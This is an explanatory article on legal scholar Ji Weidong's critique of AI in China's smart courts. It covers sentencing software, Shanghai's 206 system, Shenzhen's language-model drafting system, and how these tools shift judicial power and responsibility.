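# Ji Weidong on AI, smart courts and judicial power in China

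## Who is Ji Weidong, and what are China's smart courts?

Ji Weidong (季卫东) is a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who has written about computers in Chinese courts since 2001. He published his main article on the subject in 2018, two years after China's Supreme People's Court gave the name "smart court" (智慧法院) to a national programme. A smart court uses digital systems, some of them with artificial intelligence, to provide public services, handle cases and manage its internal affairs. Ji approves of such systems as long as they help judges decide, but he worries that the systems will come to decide cases themselves without anyone having chosen that outcome.

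### Ji's career and writings

Born in Nanchang in 1957, Ji studied law at Peking University and left for Japan after graduating in 1983. According to an older profile, Coursera's *JI Weidong*, he began teaching at Kobe University in 1990. His university's fuller profile, 上海交通大学's *季卫东* (2021), lists a doctorate from Kyoto in 1993, a full professorship at Kobe from 1996 to 2008, and then ten years as dean of law in Shanghai. His doubts about court software do not come from a dislike of computers, since he now directs the university's Center for AI Governance and Law and chairs the computational law branch of the China Computer Federation.

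Ji's older subject is legal procedure, the rules by which parties put their case, answer each other and appeal. In a 1993 essay, he observed that China's imperial codes tied punishments so tightly to offences that their drafters, given computers, might have designed software for automatic sentencing. The drafters wanted to stop officials from acting arbitrarily. Ji understood this motive but thought the effect was terrible, because the codes suppressed choice as well as arbitrary action.

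The remark proved less fanciful than it looked. In 2001 Ji wrote for a Japanese sociology-of-law journal on information technology in China's judicial reform. When courts in Shandong province drew attention in 2006 with software that calculated criminal sentences, he responded in the newspaper *Southern Weekly*, and again in a law journal in 2007. The 2018 article, 人工智能时代的司法权之变, appeared in that year's first issue of *Oriental Law* (东方法学), according to a footnote in 帅's later study of court software. The English translation, Ji's *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (2021), is rough in places.

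Ji argues in the article that software may assist a court but must not take over its judgment. In his account, judicial power, the authority to decide a case with final effect, is legitimate because a qualified and independent judge exercises it after an open contest of arguments. He strongly supports search tools and automatic record-keeping, which don't affect that basis. He objects to automatic judgments. A machine's draft may officially be only a reference text, but a judge with too many cases and a fixed deadline will sooner or later rely on it, and then the software and the company behind it share in the decision. Ji calls the end state "algorithmic dictatorship" (算法独裁), in which debate in court, appeal and the judge's own view no longer count for much. He concludes that AI, big data and cloud computing are "just auxiliary means to achieve legal justice".

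In 2019 Ji moved from warnings to questions of design with his article *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argument in the age of artificial intelligence"), which grew out of a state-funded project on big data and court modernisation. In it, he asks how lawyers could help build court software that leaves room for interpretation and dispute.

### What judges decide, and why courts wanted technology

In a Chinese court, a single judge or a panel finds the facts, applies the law to them and states the result. Judges answer for the quality of their cases for life. The court's president and division heads oversee trials, a duty the Supreme People's Court reaffirmed in *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026). These supervisors once stepped in mainly before or after a trial. *被敞视的法官* (樊, 2025) describes how digital case handling lets them follow a trial stage by stage as it happens. The Communist Party stands above the courts,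 and its political-legal commission can assign a court a task directly. *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024) describes the judiciary as "between a rock and a hard place".

Looking back at the reforms of the late 1990s, Ji says the courts turned to computers because they lacked qualified judges and money, corruption was spreading, and different courts applied the law differently. A computer network was also easier to set up than new buildings, archives and staff, so poorly equipped courts could skip that stage of development. Caseloads added to the pressure, and by the time of the 2018 article they were growing at double-digit rates every year. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, finds much the same reasons in the official account of the 2010s, which cites rapidly growing workloads and public demand for faster and fairer judgments.

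These motives lead to different uses of software. An overloaded judge needs help with paperwork, while the obvious remedy for bribery or inconsistent rulings is software that monitors judges or limits their choices. Chinese court systems have tried to do both from early on, often in the same program.

### From databases to smart courts

Legal computing in China is older than the court reforms. In 1983 Gong Xiangrui and Li Keqiang, who later became premier, published an article on computerising legal work. Ten years later Zhao Tingguang of Wuhan University led the development of a criminal-law program that, by Ji's count, more than 100 courts, prosecutors' offices and law firms adopted. It was an expert system, a program in which people write the rules by hand, the user enters the facts of a case, and the software works out what the rules imply. The reasoning of such a system is easy to inspect,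 but it can apply only the rules that people have written into it.

Inside the courts, computing began in the 1980s and stayed for a long time at the level of office work and shared records. The Supreme People's Court changed the scale on 20 October 1999, with its first five-year reform outline. It wanted courts to have trial records, case documents, personnel files and statistics largely on computers by the end of 2001, and it planned a network to connect itself with the high and intermediate courts below it. Ji reads three intended functions out of this plan:

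1. As a tool for trials, the computer helps judges and lawyers to obtain case materials and to record what happens in court.
2. As a device for management, it stores and transmits trial data, so that the court's leadership knows how each case is going.
3. As a window for observation, it opens hearings and case handling to public view, for instance by live broadcast.

The Haidian District Court in Beijing attached penalties to the second function. Under rules that took effect in April 1998, it required staff to enter data during trials, had a computer unit check the entries every quarter, tested clerks' skills and punished negligence. Ji relates these rules to Michel Foucault, the French theorist of discipline and surveillance, and to power that works through small, exact routines.

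In 2002 the Supreme People's Court issued regulations and a construction plan for the national court network and launched a project to build it. Ji treats these rules as the groundwork for everything later. Online access for the public and lawyers came more slowly, with a public website on the progress of trials in 2014 and a service platform for lawyers at the end of 2015. In 2016 the concept of the smart court entered the national strategy for information technology, and the Supreme People's Court promoted it at that year's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen.

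Ji warns against equating a smart court with trial by AI, and the early systems support his point. In 2012 the Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate People's Court introduced C2J, an aid for judges with 35 subsystems. They covered the work around a decision, such as case submission, remote hearings, the analysis of judgments and a mobile app for case handling. (The president of the Shanghai High People's Court at the time gave the same number for the whole city's trial-support system, so the figure may not refer to C2J alone.) At the end of 2016 the Beijing High Court launched "Intelligence Judge", which soon acquired the nickname "robot judge" although it was a research aid.

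In June 2017 the Party's political-legal commission sent more than a dozen scholars to Shanghai, Nanjing and Guiyang to look at pilot reforms of the judicial system. Ji reports that local officials had by then shifted from presenting new institutions to presenting new technology.

### The 206 system

Shanghai's "206" system for criminal cases went further than its predecessors. It is named after 6 February 2017, when Party leaders assigned the project to the Shanghai High People's Court. The court built it with the police, the prosecutors and the speech-technology company iFlytek, and began trial operation on 3 May. The court's president at the time, who was responsible for the project, describes it proudly and in detail in Cui (2017), *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*.

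Police, prosecutors and judges work on one shared platform. The software uses character recognition to read the case file, extracts names, events and items of evidence, and compares them with a checklist for the offence and the stage of the proceedings, since an arrest needs less proof than a conviction. It flags missing items, procedural defects and contradictions between pieces of evidence. Other functions suggest similar cases, offer a reference point for the sentence and generate documents. The first checklists covered 18 offences. The checklists are hand-written rules, much like those in an expert system, but the 206 system combines them with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data. By the end of June 2017, the system's database held about 16 million judgments.

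The pattern-finding matters most in sentencing. Wu and Lin report in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) that the system weighs more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the offence, and recommends a sentence based on past verdicts. Prosecutors use the recommendation when they negotiate guilty pleas with defendants. Using data from Shanghai's prosecutors, Wu and Lin found that cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations made with the system's help, against 65.6% of the others. Judges still decide the verdict and the sentence, and they reject some recommendations. But the higher acceptance rate is weak evidence of better sentences, because the same system also advises judges.

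### Language models in Shenzhen and beyond

When Ji published his article in 2018, no court had software that could write a usable page of legal reasoning. Large language models have since made this possible. They are machine-learning systems trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues, so they can draft prose on request. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began a project with a Chinese AI company in 2023 and put its system into service on 28 June 2024. According to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), eleven judges worked on the project full time, in a role similar to that of product managers. The developers trained an existing Chinese model further on statutes, judicial interpretations, published judgments and legal scholarship. To limit invented citations, the system also searches authoritative legal databases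 while it writes.

The Shenzhen court's software began with civil and commercial cases and now handles administrative and criminal ones too. When a claim arrives, it checks the filing, extracts parties, dates, sums and evidence from the file, identifies the points in dispute and proposes questions for the hearing. Its central function, generating reasons for the judge's decision, comes last. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied the court and found that the judge reaches an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. Only the judge may find the facts, choose the law and decide the outcome, and the designers ruled out any button that would produce a conclusion with one click.

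The system had contributed to more than 600,000 cases by June 2026 and more than 700,000 by 31 August, according to a white paper on the project that 吴 (2026) reported on in the *Southern Metropolis Daily* article *从辅助办案到数智原生*. It had helped to read the files in 609,000 cases, prepare or run 269,000 hearings and draft 678,000 documents. The newest additions are agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Some extract facts and do legal calculations for a particular type of dispute. Others track deadlines and, once the judge confirms, prepare procedural documents and close the file.

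Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three every working day. That was 249 more than the year before and, according to Zheng in the *South China Morning Post*, 261 above the average for Guangdong province. The rate of appeals fell by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts changed a ruling or sent it back fell by 65%. It is hard to tell how much of this the software achieved. The white paper also credits changes in court management, more specialised trial teams and better motivation, and 吴 reports no comparison with similar courts that lacked the system. Some judges who handle small loan disputes told the Hong Kong legal scholar Liu Zhuang, a co-author of the Shenzhen study, that their cases need too little reasoning for the system to matter. Others found it weak on the most complex cases, though several company-law judges disagreed and used it for those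 cases.

The name "smart court" may be going out of use. Backer (2025), in *Smart Court, Smarter Party*, cites Susan Finder, a specialist on the Supreme People's Court, who observed that the term seems to have dropped out of that court's 2024 work report. The programme is continuing, though. The Supreme People's Court has built Shenzhen's functions into the case-handling platform that all Chinese courts share, and 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a short news item from September, reports that the pilot covers 23 intermediate and basic courts in 11 provinces.

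The Supreme People's Court gave its own account of the pilot on 20 November 2026. It said it runs a language model on the courts' internal network, holds the rights to the model, and trained it on laws, judicial interpretations and a large number of decided cases. The court collected comments on draft rules for AI-assisted trials at two meetings with legislators, scholars, lawyers and ministries. The participants agreed that judges should lead with technology assisting them, that the quality of judgments comes before speed, and that no court should rush ahead just to be first.

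## Why does Ji think software cannot replace a judge's judgment?

Ji's case against automatic judgment began with a much simpler program than those in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A district court in Shandong province used it to calculate criminal sentences from facts a judge entered, a practice Ji calls computer sentencing (电脑量刑). His objections range from the nature of law to the state of Chinese databases. Language models have made some of them outdated, but others still apply to today's systems as much as to the early program.

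### The sentencing software in Zichuan

The Zichuan District Court in the city of Zibo had worked on the program with a Beijing software company since 2003, according to International Business Times' *Justice at the Click of a Mouse in China*. *刑事政策之量刑思辯* ("Reflections on sentencing in criminal policy"), by the Taiwanese scholars Liu Yu-Wei and Liou Hann-Rong, describes how it worked. The court sorted more than 1,300 closed cases into 11 types of offence, including theft, robbery and bribery. It recorded each offender's acts and sentence, and turned the results into standards for new cases.

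In one such case, a man had wounded someone with a blade and then turned himself in to the police. The judge entered the injury, and the program showed six months for intentional injury. After the judge entered the surrender, it cut the sentence by 30%, or 1.8 months, to 4.2 months. The whole process took three minutes.

Ji dates the experiment to 2006, but the court was already using the software in March 2004, and his footnote cites a Beijing newspaper report from May 2004 that caused a first controversy. The press reported on the software again in 2006. The developer, Qin Ye, told a Hong Kong newspaper that the program had by then helped to decide more than 1,500 cases and covered about 100 offences, including murder and crimes against state security. The court had probably extended it since the version with 11 types.

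The court's president, Wang Jiandong, defended the program by saying that judges in his rural, mountainous district generally had low professional standards and often abused their discretion, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes in a case. He said software would hold them to a common standard. In AFP's *Software Does The Job Quicker For Chinese Judges* (2006), another judge, Wang Hongmei, similarly said the software was meant to prevent different penalties for the same crime. AFP added that the judges kept the final say.

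Some foreign reports left out that detail. In *Chinese computers to decide death sentences*, Thomas (2006) wrote on a British computing site that a machine would now determine punishments up to execution, although a Chinese district court cannot pass a death sentence. According to a news story quoted in Slashdot's *Programmed Sentencing in China* (2006), newspapers in China called the software a farce and a sign of the "laziness of the court", and said it would do nothing about corruption.

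Ji was less critical than either group. Corruption and erratic rulings had badly damaged public trust, and there had even been "yin and yang" judgments, two conflicting versions of the same decision. He understood why judges and parties hoped a computer would make judges' use of discretion more transparent, and he gave the court credit for trying.

### An old habit of fixed penalties

Ji also thought that computer sentencing caught on easily in China because the imperial codes, which he had criticised in 1993, left behind a habit of expecting a fixed penalty for every offence. People with that habit, he argued, will readily accept a machine that turns facts into penalties. He objected to both the codes and the machine because he believed the value of a legal procedure lies in the room it gives to choice.

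Not all historians would describe imperial law this way. Ma Xiaohong (2009), in *"确定性"与中国古代法* ("'Certainty' and ancient Chinese law"), argues that certainty is the wrong standard for judging it. In Ma's view, imperial law had neither the rational certainty that the sociologist Max Weber found in modern law nor its opposite, case-by-case justice without fixed rules. If so, the wording of the codes is a poor guide to how mechanically officials applied them. Ji's argument does not depend on this history, though. Corruption and uneven rulings explain the court's decision well enough, and the United States, which had no history of imperial codes, turned to sentencing by formula in the 1980s.

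### What a calculation leaves out

In a hypothetical theft, a kitchen worker takes 4,000 yuan from the till of a restaurant that owes her two months' wages. She confesses the next day and returns the money. A judge using software like Zichuan would enter the offence, the sum, the confession and the repayment, and the software would produce a sentence in months.

Ji first objects that such a program treats the law as only its text. It can reason from conditions to a penalty and compare a case with stored ones, but it leaves out anything beyond the text, such as ideas of natural justice, the protection of rights or the balancing of interests. The unpaid wages will not affect the sentence unless somebody has written a rule about them.

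A programmer could easily write one. But then the software would contain one rule that calls for severity towards employees who steal and another that calls for leniency towards people whom the victim has wronged. Both are valid, and they pull in opposite directions. To choose between them, a judge needs a meta-rule, a rule that says which of several valid rules or values takes priority, and Ji holds that software cannot properly represent these. He overstates the point. Lawyers have long used simple meta-rules, for instance that a later statute overrides an earlier one, and these are easy to program. The real difficulty begins where values conflict and people have not agreed on an order. (Ji himself later looked for ways to calculate one.)

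Ji is also concerned about knowledge that is missing from the case file. A local judge may know that restaurants in the district hold back wages until the new year and that workers have no practical way to claim them. She may notice from the owner's manner that he is lying about the debt. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words. It matters for the free evaluation of evidence, the principle that judges weigh evidence by their own reasoned conviction, but standardised sentencing ignores it. In Ji's view, tacit knowledge sets the limit on what expert systems and AI can do in a trial.

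The next difficulty is specific to China, where, Ji writes, statutes tend to be short and slogan-like. Some express a duty with "should" and others with "must", and nobody has defined important terms such as "reasonable". Local and ministerial rules often contradict each other. Ji fears that if courts settle these problems in software too early, judges will never learn to settle them by interpretation, legal education and legal reasoning will suffer, and trials will become a game of searching and guessing. This harm would occur even if the software worked perfectly.

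Finally, Ji thinks the databases are not good enough. Chinese research on legal reasoning is thin, so a developer who simply formalises the statutes and adds a few rules of interpretation may produce a program that runs in circles. Separate databases contradict each other and need reconciling. The law also keeps changing. If the legislature raised the sum at which theft becomes a crime, the developers would have to correct every rule that depends on it, and a single oversight could cause errors throughout the system.

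### Why the US Sentencing Guidelines are a poor precedent

Ji rejects the comparison between computer sentencing and the US federal Sentencing Guidelines, which defenders of the software could cite as a model. Congress set up a commission in 1984 to write the Guidelines so that similar offenders would receive similar sentences. Ji regards them as something like a technical manual for using discretion. They put into writing the usual sentences that courts had followed informally, and they add explicit policies, such as priority for compensating victims and special factors for corporate crime. They have an open moral purpose, and courts can test them against the constitution.

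This description is generous. Until January 2005, when the Supreme Court ended their binding force, federal judges had to read the sentencing range off a table of offence levels and criminal records. The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie, whom Liu and Liou discuss, complained about sentencing tables in nearly the terms that Ji uses for software, saying that even a kind judge merely carries out the table. A paper table can therefore bind a judge as tightly as a program can, and Zichuan's judges were, at least officially, freer than the federal judges had been. Ji's argument is stronger on openness, since anyone can read the policies in the Guidelines and challenge them in court, which is much harder to do with weights inside a program.

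China later adopted its own written guidelines. Cai Xilei (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* ("Foreign experience and a Chinese plan for sentencing information systems"), reports that they have had a mixed reception after more than ten years of use. Cai proposes adding a database where judges can look up the most similar past cases and see the range of sentences, as courts in Canada, Australia and Japan have done. A judge in the restaurant case would then see a range instead of a single figure, and would have to decide where in it the kitchen worker's sentence should fall.

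### The limits of prediction

Machine learning avoids some of these problems because a program can find patterns in past sentencing decisions without anyone having to write down every rule. For example, the sentencing model for theft in Shanghai's 206 system was trained on 300,000 theft cases from across the country. In his 2019 article, Ji concedes that such statistics can correct an error in a single case, but warns that they may also preserve an error that runs through the whole system.

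Ji gives no formula, but the point can be illustrated by treating each past sentence as f + b + e, where f is the fair sentence for the facts, b is a bias that all judges share and e is the individual judge's deviation. Across many cases the deviations cancel out, and the average approaches f + b. More data therefore brings the program closer to f + b but does not remove the shared bias.

Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The boundaries of sentencing discretion"), uses statistics to examine such deviations in nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The identity of the judge explained between 5% and 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, a few departed from it markedly, and even fewer did so for several offences. Wu Yuhao suggests respecting the discretion of the majority and examining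 the outliers. This is a sensible use of data, but it takes the collective pattern as the standard, so it would not detect a bias shared by all of Beijing's judges, such as excessive harshness towards migrant workers. The figures also come from a capital city after years of sentencing reform, so they are weak evidence about rural Shandong in 2004.

In *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("The reshaping effects of judicial AI and their limits"), Ma Changshan (2020) is more hopeful about shared bias. When a crowd makes a decision, individual errors cancel out unless a shared prejudice distorts the result. Ma thinks past judgments largely avoid this problem because they come from people with the same professional background and knowledge. Ji's position is stronger, because shared training is one of the most likely sources of shared prejudice, and judges who work under the same superiors and criminal policy will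 tend to err in the same direction.

The data also has simpler faults. Ji cites a 2015 survey by the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, in which 43% of judges said the case information they had to collect was poorly targeted and did not keep up with new laws. Half said the system required too many items, and 61.59% said entries were not accurate enough and the software did not check key information automatically. These are opinions from one survey, not measured error rates, and software that reads case files directly now does some of the typing. But such software cannot fix another problem Ji mentions, which is that some courts falsified data to improve their performance figures. Ji warns that a program that learns from such records will repeat their mistakes.

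Even with accurate records, someone must choose what to include, such as which period and region to cover. Ma Changshan notes that the 206 system's evidence checklists for homicide drew mainly on 591 Shanghai cases closed between 2012 and 2016. A program trained on cases from a fixed period may also keep the law as it was then, since courts develop new rights and rules through cases that depart from earlier patterns.

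Forecasts of judgments also differ from weather forecasts because the people concerned react to them. Ji writes that lawyers and judges predict how others will read the rules and the facts, then predict each other's predictions, in a continuing feedback loop. He concludes that legal reasoning cannot work like a set of axioms. The same feedback can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If software predicts eight months for the kitchen worker, the prosecutor may offer eight, her lawyer may advise her to accept, and the judge may see the same figure on the screen. An eight-month sentence would then enter the database as further confirmation of the forecast. This could happen in Shanghai, where the 206 system advises both prosecutors and judges.

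### What language models have changed

In 2019 Ji also gave technical reasons for his doubts. He argued that computers lacked common sense, so they could not tell which of countless possibilities mattered when a problem had no fixed frame, and that the symbols they processed had no direct link to things in the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had named this second difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Ji's example was an image program that could not simply recognise a large grey animal, but gave a 92% chance of an elephant and an 8% chance of a rhinoceros. He concluded that courts could use AI only for single, fairly elementary tasks. In 2017, everyone at a discussion at Microsoft's headquarters had agreed that automatic judgments were impossible for the foreseeable future, because a judge has to understand people's minds.

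These judgments now look outdated. Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (2026) report in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* ("Judicial uses of AI must hold the human bottom line") that a Chinese model called Faguan (法观) has passed the national legal qualification exam. They add that exam results do not prove professional competence, which includes finding facts, organising a procedure and weighing interests, and that models still invent statutes and precedents. This is a much narrower reservation than Ji's. A program without usable common sense could not follow the stories in an exam paper, and Shenzhen's system drafts legal reasons from real files. Philosophers may still dispute whether the system understands those files, but its designers would have had little reason to rule out one-click conclusions if it could not produce them.

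Several of the objections from 2018 are weaker against a language model because it learns from the text of many judgments. It does not get stuck in a loop because its vocabulary is too small, and it can apply "reasonable" without a definition because the word appears in so many of those judgments. It also picks up judges' unwritten habits as long as these leave traces in text, though what everybody in the district knows about the restaurant may leave none. It can rank two conflicting rules and explain the ranking, but it has no authority to decide that one value should prevail over another.

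Ji's own prediction about AI weakens any argument that relies on the limits of machines. He opens his 2018 article with a genetically modified rabbit and the Go program AlphaGo, and announces that "singularity is close", meaning that AI will soon surpass human intelligence. Yet he later doubts that even a system with deep learning could reach a fair and convincing judgment in a difficult case. The article's history may explain the contradiction. In the part on sentencing, Ji cites the website of the US Sentencing Commission, which he accessed on 20 September 2006, five days before his newspaper article on Shandong appeared. He seems to have reused arguments about the expert systems of that time and added a newer introduction.

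The two positions are compatible only if a judgment requires something besides intelligence. For Ji, that is the legitimacy a court gets from an independent judge and an open contest of arguments. Better reasoning would not give a program this legitimacy, just as a spectator in the gallery may not sentence the thief, however brilliant she is. Ji adds that the essence of the rule of law is to convince people, not to force them. This gives his opponents some support, because if a program explained a decision to the kitchen worker more fully and patiently than an overworked judge did, she might find it more convincing. To argue that a judge should still decide, Ji needs the further premise that whoever makes a decision must be able to answer for it.

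Ma Changshan draws the line elsewhere, between formal justice, the equal application of the same rules to like cases, which AI can promote, and substantive justice, the right result in a complicated case, which it can hardly achieve. Part of the argument, like Ji's point about meta-rules, is that justice contains conflicting values with no fixed order among them. Ma Changshan also mentions a test in which software reached the same result as the European Court of Human Rights in 79% of 584 cases, but replies that finding correlations is not judging. Wang Yijue (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* ("A substantive approach to standardised sentencing in the age of AI"), agrees that an accurately predicted sentence need not be just.

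Ma Changshan gives the example of Liao Dan, who forged a hospital's seal to get treatment for his wife's kidney disease and cheated the hospital of more than 170,000 yuan over four years. In 2012 a Beijing court convicted him of fraud but suspended his three-year sentence. A current language model could write equally good arguments for that outcome and for sending him to prison. People who care about justice disagree about which is right, but a court has to choose one and defend it to both the hospital and Liao.

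## Who holds power and responsibility when software helps decide a case?

When two outcomes are arguable, a court can defend its choice only if someone made that choice and can explain it. Ji's central argument is that software that drafts judgments will gradually make it unclear who that person is, even if the rules still assign the decision to the judge. Later research supports his fear that judges are losing freedom, but suggests that court leaders gain more from this than software companies do.

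### Ji's argument step by step

Ji starts from the privileges of judges. They obey only the law, their decisions are final, and they have secure jobs and a degree of immunity. He justifies these privileges by strict selection and open debate, often with review by a third court. (Chinese cases normally end after one appeal, so Ji is describing modern courts in general and not China's in particular.)

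This starting point is a view about what makes power legitimate, and no experiment could refute it. The steps that follow are predictions about how people behave. Ji gave no measurements for them, but researchers could test each one.

| Ji's prediction | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| Software drafts judgments, and judges review them. | Courts keep using software only for searches and paperwork. |
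| Caseloads, deadlines and habit lead judges to adopt the drafts. | Busy judges correct errors that researchers plant in drafts as often as judges with time to spare. |
| The judge and the software company now decide jointly. | Outcomes stay the same when a court changes its supplier. |
| Responsibility blurs, and each can blame the other. | Court records show who made each choice, and disciplinary bodies reject the software as an excuse. |
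| Debate and appeal lose their point. | Good arguments at the hearing change results as often as before, and appeal courts still catch the software's errors. |

Ji discusses only the judge's excuse, that the machine had a large part in the decision. The company can also excuse itself by saying that it supplied only a reference text and that the judge signed the judgment.

Ji expects the resulting algorithmic dictatorship to reduce judges to objects and weaken the authority of the courts. He calls big data and AI the "guillotine" of court debate. But if the judge hears the parties and decides before requesting a draft from the software, their arguments can still affect the result. Debate becomes pointless only if the draft comes first, or if the judge ignores whatever the parties add to it.

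Appeals could also lose their value if both courts trust the same software, though Ji doesn't spell this out. Suppose 10 of every 100 judgments contain a serious error, the losing party always appeals, and an independent appeal court misses 30% of the errors. Three errors would survive, but as many as ten could survive if they came from software that both courts trust. The fall in appeals and reversals in Shenzhen could therefore mean either that the judgments improved or that the higher court became less likely to disagree with them.

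### How far judges rely on software

The figures from Shanghai's 206 system support Ji only modestly, since judges still rejected about a quarter of the sentencing recommendations made with its help. Evidence from the United States also suggests that judges' habits can limit the influence of software. In 2011 Kentucky began to require judges to consult a risk score when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their decisions at first and then drifted back towards their old practice.

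Some Chinese judges face more pressure to follow software than Kentucky's judges, who could ignore the score with few consequences. Luo, who combined fieldwork with an analysis of documents, describes systems that compare a judge's draft with earlier rulings and warn of any deviation. Some also propose a correction. A judge who wants to depart from the pattern must first justify this to the court's leaders. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province described software that drafts entire opinions as "multiple-choice justice". Luo gives no figure for how often judges give in, so the evidence of pressure to conform is clearer than the evidence that judges do conform. This pressure adds to Ji's explanation, which relies on tiredness and habit, because even an energetic judge has a reason to follow the software if disagreeing means extra work and the attention of her superiors.

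Software can also influence a judge without proposing a result. Chen and Xu warn of automation bias, the tendency to check a suggestion less carefully because it comes from a machine. They point out that a summary of the evidence or a ranking of similar cases affects what the judge notices first. They would therefore limit software according to how its output affects the case, because a line between clerical work and judgment would miss this influence.

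Shenzhen's procedure, in which the judge decides before the model writes the reasons, is the best practical answer to Ji so far. But the Shenzhen court shares his concern. In May 2026 it published guidelines on AI agents with three research institutions, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* ("Guidelines for the use of agents in the judiciary"). One of the two drafters was Liu Zhuang, who had studied the court's system. The guidelines warn that a judge might tell an agent to "generate the judgment" and skip the fact-finding and legal reasoning, or might hand over the assessment of evidence. The result would be an automated chain of decisions, and the judicial responsibility system (司法责任制), the rules that make judges answerable for their cases, would exist in name only.

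The guidelines forbid courts from giving AI agents any power to decide. Developers must make the software refuse requests for a suggested ruling. The software must also stop at every key decision until a person confirms, but that person can confirm without having thought about the case. Judges in Shenzhen close an average of about three cases per working day, which leaves less than three hours for each one, including reading the file, holding the hearing and checking the draft.

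### Power may move up instead of out

Ji expects judges to lose power to the companies that write the software. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that the systems strengthen the leaders of the court instead. Before the judicial responsibility reforms of the mid-2010s, a judge's draft often took effect only after a court leader had signed it, a practice that invited corruption and meddling. The reforms took away this power and required leaders to record any intervention. But leaders kept a duty to supervise four types of case:

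- group disputes that may affect social stability
- complicated cases with a significant impact on society
- cases that may conflict with earlier decisions of the same court or a higher one
- cases in which somebody has accused the judge of violations

Many leaders became reluctant to carry out this duty because supervision could look like illegal interference. Courts then turned to software to show leaders when they had to step in and how. The intermediate court in Yibin, Sichuan province, converted the four types into checklists and a decision tree. Its platform scans new cases and sends the sensitive ones to a court leader, who must choose a response from a menu. The leader can read the file, attend the hearing, demand a report or replace the judge. A leader who disagrees with a ruling may not change it directly, but can refer the case to a meeting of judges or to the court's adjudication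 committee. The platform records a leader's failure to respond. When a judge misses a deadline, the platform can freeze the case until a leader releases it.

A similar platform in Jiangxi province monitors 41 points in the judicial process where misconduct could occur. Papagianneas took both examples from official reports on model projects, which show what the courts wanted to achieve but not whether judges now behave differently. According to the Jiangxi report, some local courts made little use of the platform, and judges were reluctant to object when a higher court changed their rulings, even though they were invited to do so through the platform.

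Fan Chuanming's 2024 article *被敞视的法官* ("Judges under constant view"), cited in the first section, explains how such a system could influence judges even when nobody is watching. Fan compares it to the panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether the guard is looking at them. Judges likewise cannot see when a supervisor opens one of their cases. Courts in the city of Taizhou, for example, supervise cases using 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue alerts. The records also feed into evaluations and promotions, so Fan expects judges who think of their careers to use less discretion and follow the standard solution. This prediction is plausible, but Fan bases it on theory and official documents, not a survey of judges.

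Figures from the Supreme People's Court suggest that court leaders have regained much of their influence. Its annual work report of March 2026 says they reviewed 14.163 million cases in 2025, equal to 39% of the cases that courts closed that year. Fan notes that officially promoting such reviews strengthens the old hierarchy. The total doesn't show how often a leader changed the outcome or how much software contributed, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges and software companies decide cases between them.

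The Supreme People's Court is also gaining control over local courts. Local courts used to build their own systems, which were often incompatible. The Supreme People's Court is now moving them all to one national platform, from which it can extract trial data in real time. In the same report, the court describes the change as a move from supervision after the event to warnings and prevention.

On present evidence, more power has moved up the court hierarchy than out to companies. Yibin's court wrote its own checklists, and Luo found that internal court authorities often define what counts as a similar case. Judges worked on the design of Shenzhen's system, and the Supreme People's Court holds the rights to its own model. Still, researchers who rely on court documents may underestimate the companies' influence. Those documents may not record an engineer's choice of a default setting or alert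 threshold, and a court leader who demands fewer deviations still needs someone to define "deviation" in code. Ji saw part of the rival explanation, since he also criticised "data cages", systems that use data to confine judges' discretion, but he paid less attention to who controls them.

### The courts' case for control

The courts have good reasons to want such systems. They accepted 37.5 million cases in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, and the authorities punished 1,004 court staff that year for misusing their powers over trials and enforcement. A platform that records every step makes it riskier for a judge to take a bribe or for a division head to do a friend a favour than it was under the old system of oral instructions and private approvals. Research that Papagianneas reviews found that the duty to record interventions made leaders more hesitant to intervene, although some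 still avoided leaving a record. Ji also concedes that complete records may make it somewhat harder to shirk responsibility.

The Supreme People's Court adds that a single platform helps judges apply the law consistently, connect related cases in different regions and detect fake lawsuits. It reports that regions that had tested the platform for more than six months had lower rates of appeals and requests for retrial than the country as a whole. But it gives no earlier figures for those regions, whose rates may already have been below average.

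A deeper objection is that Ji compares software with a carefully selected, independent judge, whom many Chinese litigants may never have met. The president of the Zichuan court defended his sentencing software on much the same ground. Where a judge takes bribes or follows instructions by telephone, a standard draft may be an improvement. Ji can reply that better selection of judges and more open hearings would address the causes of such misconduct, and that monitoring only treats symptoms. Monitoring can expose a judge who departs from the expected result for money, but it offers little protection if the court's leaders expect the wrong result.

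### What the laws and court rules provide

When Ji wrote his article, China was revising its laws on courts and judges. He asked lawmakers to define clearly who conducts a trial and to set out the rights and duties of judicial assistants. He also wanted rules for the courts' data departments, their computer engineers and the huge business of outsourced data processing. He complained that the drafts hardly reflected the changes technology had brought.

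The final laws met part of this request. The court organisation law of 2018 makes judges responsible for finding the facts and applying the law in their cases. It also makes the court's president responsible for all of the court's work, including supervising trials, so it did not settle the tension between judges and their leaders. Under this law and the revised judges' law of 2019, assistants examine case materials and draft documents under a judge's direction. Courts may employ technical staff, but neither law specifies what an engineer may decide or regulates outsourced software. As a result, a program can now do much of an assistant's work without a legally defined role like the assistant's.

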